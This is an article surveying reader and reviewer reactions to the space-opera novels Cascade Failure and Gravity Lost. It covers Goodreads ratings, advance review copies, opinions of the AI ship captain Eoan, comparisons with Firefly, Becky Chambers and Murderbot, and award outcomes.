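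A few readers wanted more danger. The novelist Geonn Cannon gave the book two stars on Goodreads and wrote that it "has all its sharp edges sanded off". The Galesburg reviewer also noticed the lack of danger, but was more cheerful about "not worrying too much that anyone important will die".

### Ratings on Goodreads

Goodreads has by far the most opinions. The figures for *Cascade Failure* are from March 2026 and those for *Gravity Lost* are from June 2026.

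| Rating | *Cascade Failure* | *Gravity Lost* |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 1,216 (30%) | 577 (43%) |
| Four stars | 1,595 (39%) | 560 (41%) |
| Three stars | 966 (23%) | 186 (14%) |
| Two stars | 267 (6%) | 24 (2%) |
| One star | 67 (2%) | 4 (under 1%) |
| Total | 4,111 | 1,351 |
| Average | about 3.9 | about 4.2 |

About two-thirds of the people who rated the first novel gave it four or five stars, and one in twelve gave it one or two. But these people chose to read and rate the book. Someone who picks up a space opera about a found family probably likes such stories already, and someone who gives up early may not leave a rating.

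The sequel has a higher average rating, but most people who disliked the first book would not have gone on to read it, so the rating doesn't show that the sequel is better. Several reviewers who read both preferred *Cascade Failure*, among them Kit, Jane, Lydia Wales and KMart Books. Others, such as anna b and Kristin B. Bodreau, thought Sagas had improved.

Many early reviewers had free copies. Publishers send these out before publication, often through the website NetGalley, hoping for reviews. Cannon was suspicious of the glowing early reviews and wrote that it would be understandable if the publisher or the author's friends had written them, but offered no evidence.

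The free copies don't seem to have made reviewers much kinder. At least nine reviewers on the novel's main Goodreads page acknowledge receiving one, and four of those nine either abandoned the book or were unimpressed by it. In NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, someone who couldn't tell the characters' voices apart gave the sequel two out of five. Cannon also wrote in early March 2024, before the book was on sale. Most of the 4,111 ratings probably came later, from people who had bought or borrowed the book.

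### What readers thought of Eoan

Cindy described Eoan as "an AI ship's captain you want to hug". SciFi Fan Letter found Eoan's curiosity about everything "a real joy", and Utopia State of Mind's reviewer counted Eoan among the book's favourites. In reviews of the sequel, KMart Books thought that Eoan "could have easily been a one-note presence" but was "an absolute revelation", and Cassidy named the AI as one of the characters who best show what it means to be human.

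Other readers were less impressed with Eoan. anna b, who has read both books twice, found the setting generic and "even the AI ship" "pretty ho-hum". After rereading the sequel, she wrote, "I love you Eoan but you are so so so boring". Kyra gave the sequel three stars, one for each of the three humans in the crew, and apologised for leaving Eoan out. Hank thought Sagas had missed opportunities with the ship's AI but didn't say what they were.

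ivanareadsalot belongs somewhere in between. She calls Saint, Jal and Eoan a "soldier-cyborg-AI triad that's pretty much a genre staple", but she also likes all three of them a lot.

None of these readers finds Eoan sinister or unpleasant, and their usual complaint is that there isn't enough of the character. Nicole W. finished both novels without feeling that she understood Eoan, wanted more, and was amused that other reviewers had picked Eoan as their favourite. Utopia State of Mind's reviewer, who admired Eoan, also wanted more. Many readers best remember Jal and Saint's painful shared past, but reviewers found little in the books about Eoan's several centuries of history.

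### *Firefly*, Becky Chambers and Murderbot

Many reviews make the same few comparisons, partly because the publisher promotes them. Its descriptions of the novel mention *Firefly* or Becky Chambers, and Tor's page quotes other novelists who mention Murderbot.

Mike had read nine recent novels about small spaceship crews, all marketed to fans of *Firefly*, and thought only *Cascade Failure* deserved the comparison. For him, the crew in the *Expanse* series gets too close to the people in power, and Chambers's universe is too kind. White thought the novel was even closer to *Serenity*, the film that continues *Firefly*, in which the crew also discovers a planet full of dead colonists. White matched the gruff veteran and the mechanic with characters from the film but suggested no equivalent for the captain. *Firefly*'s captain is human and the ship has no AI, so the comparison applies only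 to the people around Eoan.

Library Journal recommended Sagas to fans of Becky Chambers's *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* who would like a grittier plot. Chambers writes gentle science fiction about people looking after one another, and a StoryGraph reviewer thought the comparison was justified for once because Sagas is so good at small, everyday moments of human connection.

Chambers's novel also has a ship AI, Lovelace. In the 2020 podcast episode *Help! I'm in Love with My Starship!*, Anders and Newitz discuss her romance with a crew member, which the couple have to manage without her having a body. HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (54)* (2023) explains that in the next book she moves into an illegal android body, finds that it doesn't feel right, and sets out to live independently under a new name. Eoan is unusually settled by comparison, because they have their own command and don't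 need to leave the ship to be independent.

The blog Nonstop Reader, which gave the novel three and a half stars, compared it to a different Chambers series, the *Monk & Robot* novellas. The robot in those books walks out of the wilderness to ask people what they need. It is probably closer to Eoan in temperament, since both are friendly and very curious about humans.

The Murderbot comparison is mostly about ART, a ship AI in Martha Wells's series whose name is short for "Asshole Research Transport". Cindy thought Eoan was rather like ART, "but way less of an asshole". This suggests that Eoan is a powerful ship's mind, as fond of its humans as ART is but much more polite. But Mike calls Eoan "snarky", and AndaReadsTooMuch enjoyed a "delightfully sarcastic" AI, so the captain may be more sarcastic later in the book than in the polite first meeting with Jal.

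Anders and Newitz find it odd that in most stories of this kind the human gives the orders and the ship obeys, although the ship "is the one with all the power" and the human would die without it. Sagas instead makes the ship's AI the captain. This is the clearest difference between Eoan and many earlier ship AIs, but the reviewers who compare them don't discuss it.

### Awards and real AI

Before the novel came out, Goodreads, Polygon and The Nerd Daily all included it among their most anticipated books of 2024, according to Pan Macmillan, its Australian publisher. Such lists are a sign of good publicity, since the people who compile them often haven't read the books yet.

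Neither novel is on the shortlist in Locus' *2025 Philip K. Dick Award Nominees* (2025). The award is for science fiction first published in paperback in the United States, so *Cascade Failure*, a trade paperback, was probably eligible. Both books are also missing from the top tens in Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2025* (2025), including the one for first novels. John Wiswell's *Someone You Can Build a Nest In* won that category. Wiswell had recommended *Cascade Failure* on Goodreads a year earlier as a fun adventure with "clever prose". Sagas may have done better in other awards.

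None of these reviews uses Eoan to make a point about real AI systems, and Sagas's article about messy robots discusses only fictional ones. Somebody may have cited the novel in an essay or talk about AI, but the reviews show no sign of any influence. Dee didn't think it explored any complex political or philosophical themes, and was content with the chases and narrow escapes.
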